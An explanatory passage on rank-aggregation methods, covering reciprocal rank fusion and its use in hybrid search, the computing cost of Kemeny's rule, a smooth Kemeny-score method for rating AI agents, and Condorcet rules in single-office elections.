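Web search is different because the people who designed the methods gave computing time as a reason for using simpler ones. Dwork and colleagues called Kemeny's method especially desirable but used heuristics because computing its ranking is NP-hard. They also assumed that any method for the Web had to be efficient because of the amount of data.

A common method today is reciprocal rank fusion, which Gordon Cormack, Charles Clarke and Stefan Büttcher proposed in 2009. Each item receives

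score = sum over all lists of 1/(60 + the item's place in the list)

and a list that leaves the item out adds nothing. First place is worth 1/61, or 0.0164, and tenth place is worth 1/70, or 0.0143. The constant 60 keeps a single first place from dominating. An item that comes 61st in two lists scores 2/121, slightly more than an item that comes first in one list and is missing from the other.

This is a points rule like Borda's, but the gap in points between neighbouring ranks shrinks further down the list. The gap between first and second place is almost seven times as large as the gap between 100th and 101st. Missing items get zero, so the method avoids the guesswork about unlisted pages that hurt Borda's rule in the tests by Dwork and colleagues. But like any fixed scale of points, it can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. In the earlier example with 81 voters, it puts b ahead of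 a, although a beats both rivals head to head.

Cormack and colleagues tested the method on document collections from TREC, a series of evaluations in which people judge which documents are relevant to each query. It gave better results than the individual search systems it combined, and better results than Condorcet Fuse, a standard method that sorts documents by majority preference. These results show that the method is useful, but they are not evidence against Kemeny's rule, because Condorcet Fuse ignores the size of the margins, and in a cycle its result depends on the order in which it compares the documents. The tests also measured how many relevant documents came near the top, and a ranking that fits the majority preferences better, with a lower Kemeny score, can still be less useful to the user.

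Search products such as Elasticsearch and Microsoft's Azure AI Search offer reciprocal rank fusion for hybrid search, which merges a list of pages that match the user's words with a list of pages that are similar in meaning. Kemeny's rule does not determine how the engineer should interleave two complete lists, because each list is itself a Kemeny ranking. NP-hardness is not the obstacle when there are only two lists.

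With three or more lists, computing time matters. A simple rule can merge five lists of 100 results with at most 500 additions and a sort. Computing an exact Kemeny ranking takes far more work, which Phung and Hamel describe as a severe bottleneck in practice, and there is little time for it while a user waits for search results. Fast local search comes very close to the optimum, so engineers could get most of the benefit of Kemeny's rule. The more basic reason they don't use it is that they can measure relevance or clicks directly.

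### The case for using Kemeny's rule where it can be computed

The opposing view is that simple rules are a habit from the days of hand counting, and that anyone who can compute the ranking closest to the voters' opinions should use it. Phung and Hamel's results partly support this view, since they found exact rankings of up to about a thousand candidates. They list applications in biology, recommender systems and machine learning, where the user wants a whole ranking and a wait of some minutes matters little.

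*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot et al., 2025) evaluates AI agents by treating each task or game as a voter that ranks them. The method gives every agent a numerical rating. For each pair of agents in each vote, it adds a penalty between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 if the preferred agent has a much higher rating, one half if the ratings are equal, and close to 1 if the preferred agent has a much lower rating. The sum of the penalties is a smooth version of the Kemeny score, so a computer can reduce it through many small adjustments to the ratings, the same technique used to train neural networks.

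On 865 sets of rankings from PrefLib, every variant of the method produced orders that differed from a Kemeny ranking on at most 4.3 percent of pairs on average, or about two of the 45 pairs among ten agents. The method also scales to sizes that no exact solver could handle, and the same paper applies it to 52,958 players of the board game Diplomacy. Here the Kemeny ranking is the goal, and the method approximates it to reduce computing time.

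The case for Kemeny's rule is weaker in elections to a single office. Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, argue that a candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival should win, partly because such a candidate is often a compromise between two extremes. This argument supports every rule that meets the Condorcet criterion, and these rules can elect different candidates only in the one election in a hundred that has no Condorcet winner. Equal Vote's *Condorcet Voting*, a page by an American voting-reform group, recommends minimax for those cases, on the advice of experts including Nicolaus Tideman. When three candidates form a cycle, minimax by margins elects the same person as Kemeny's rule and needs only one number per candidate.
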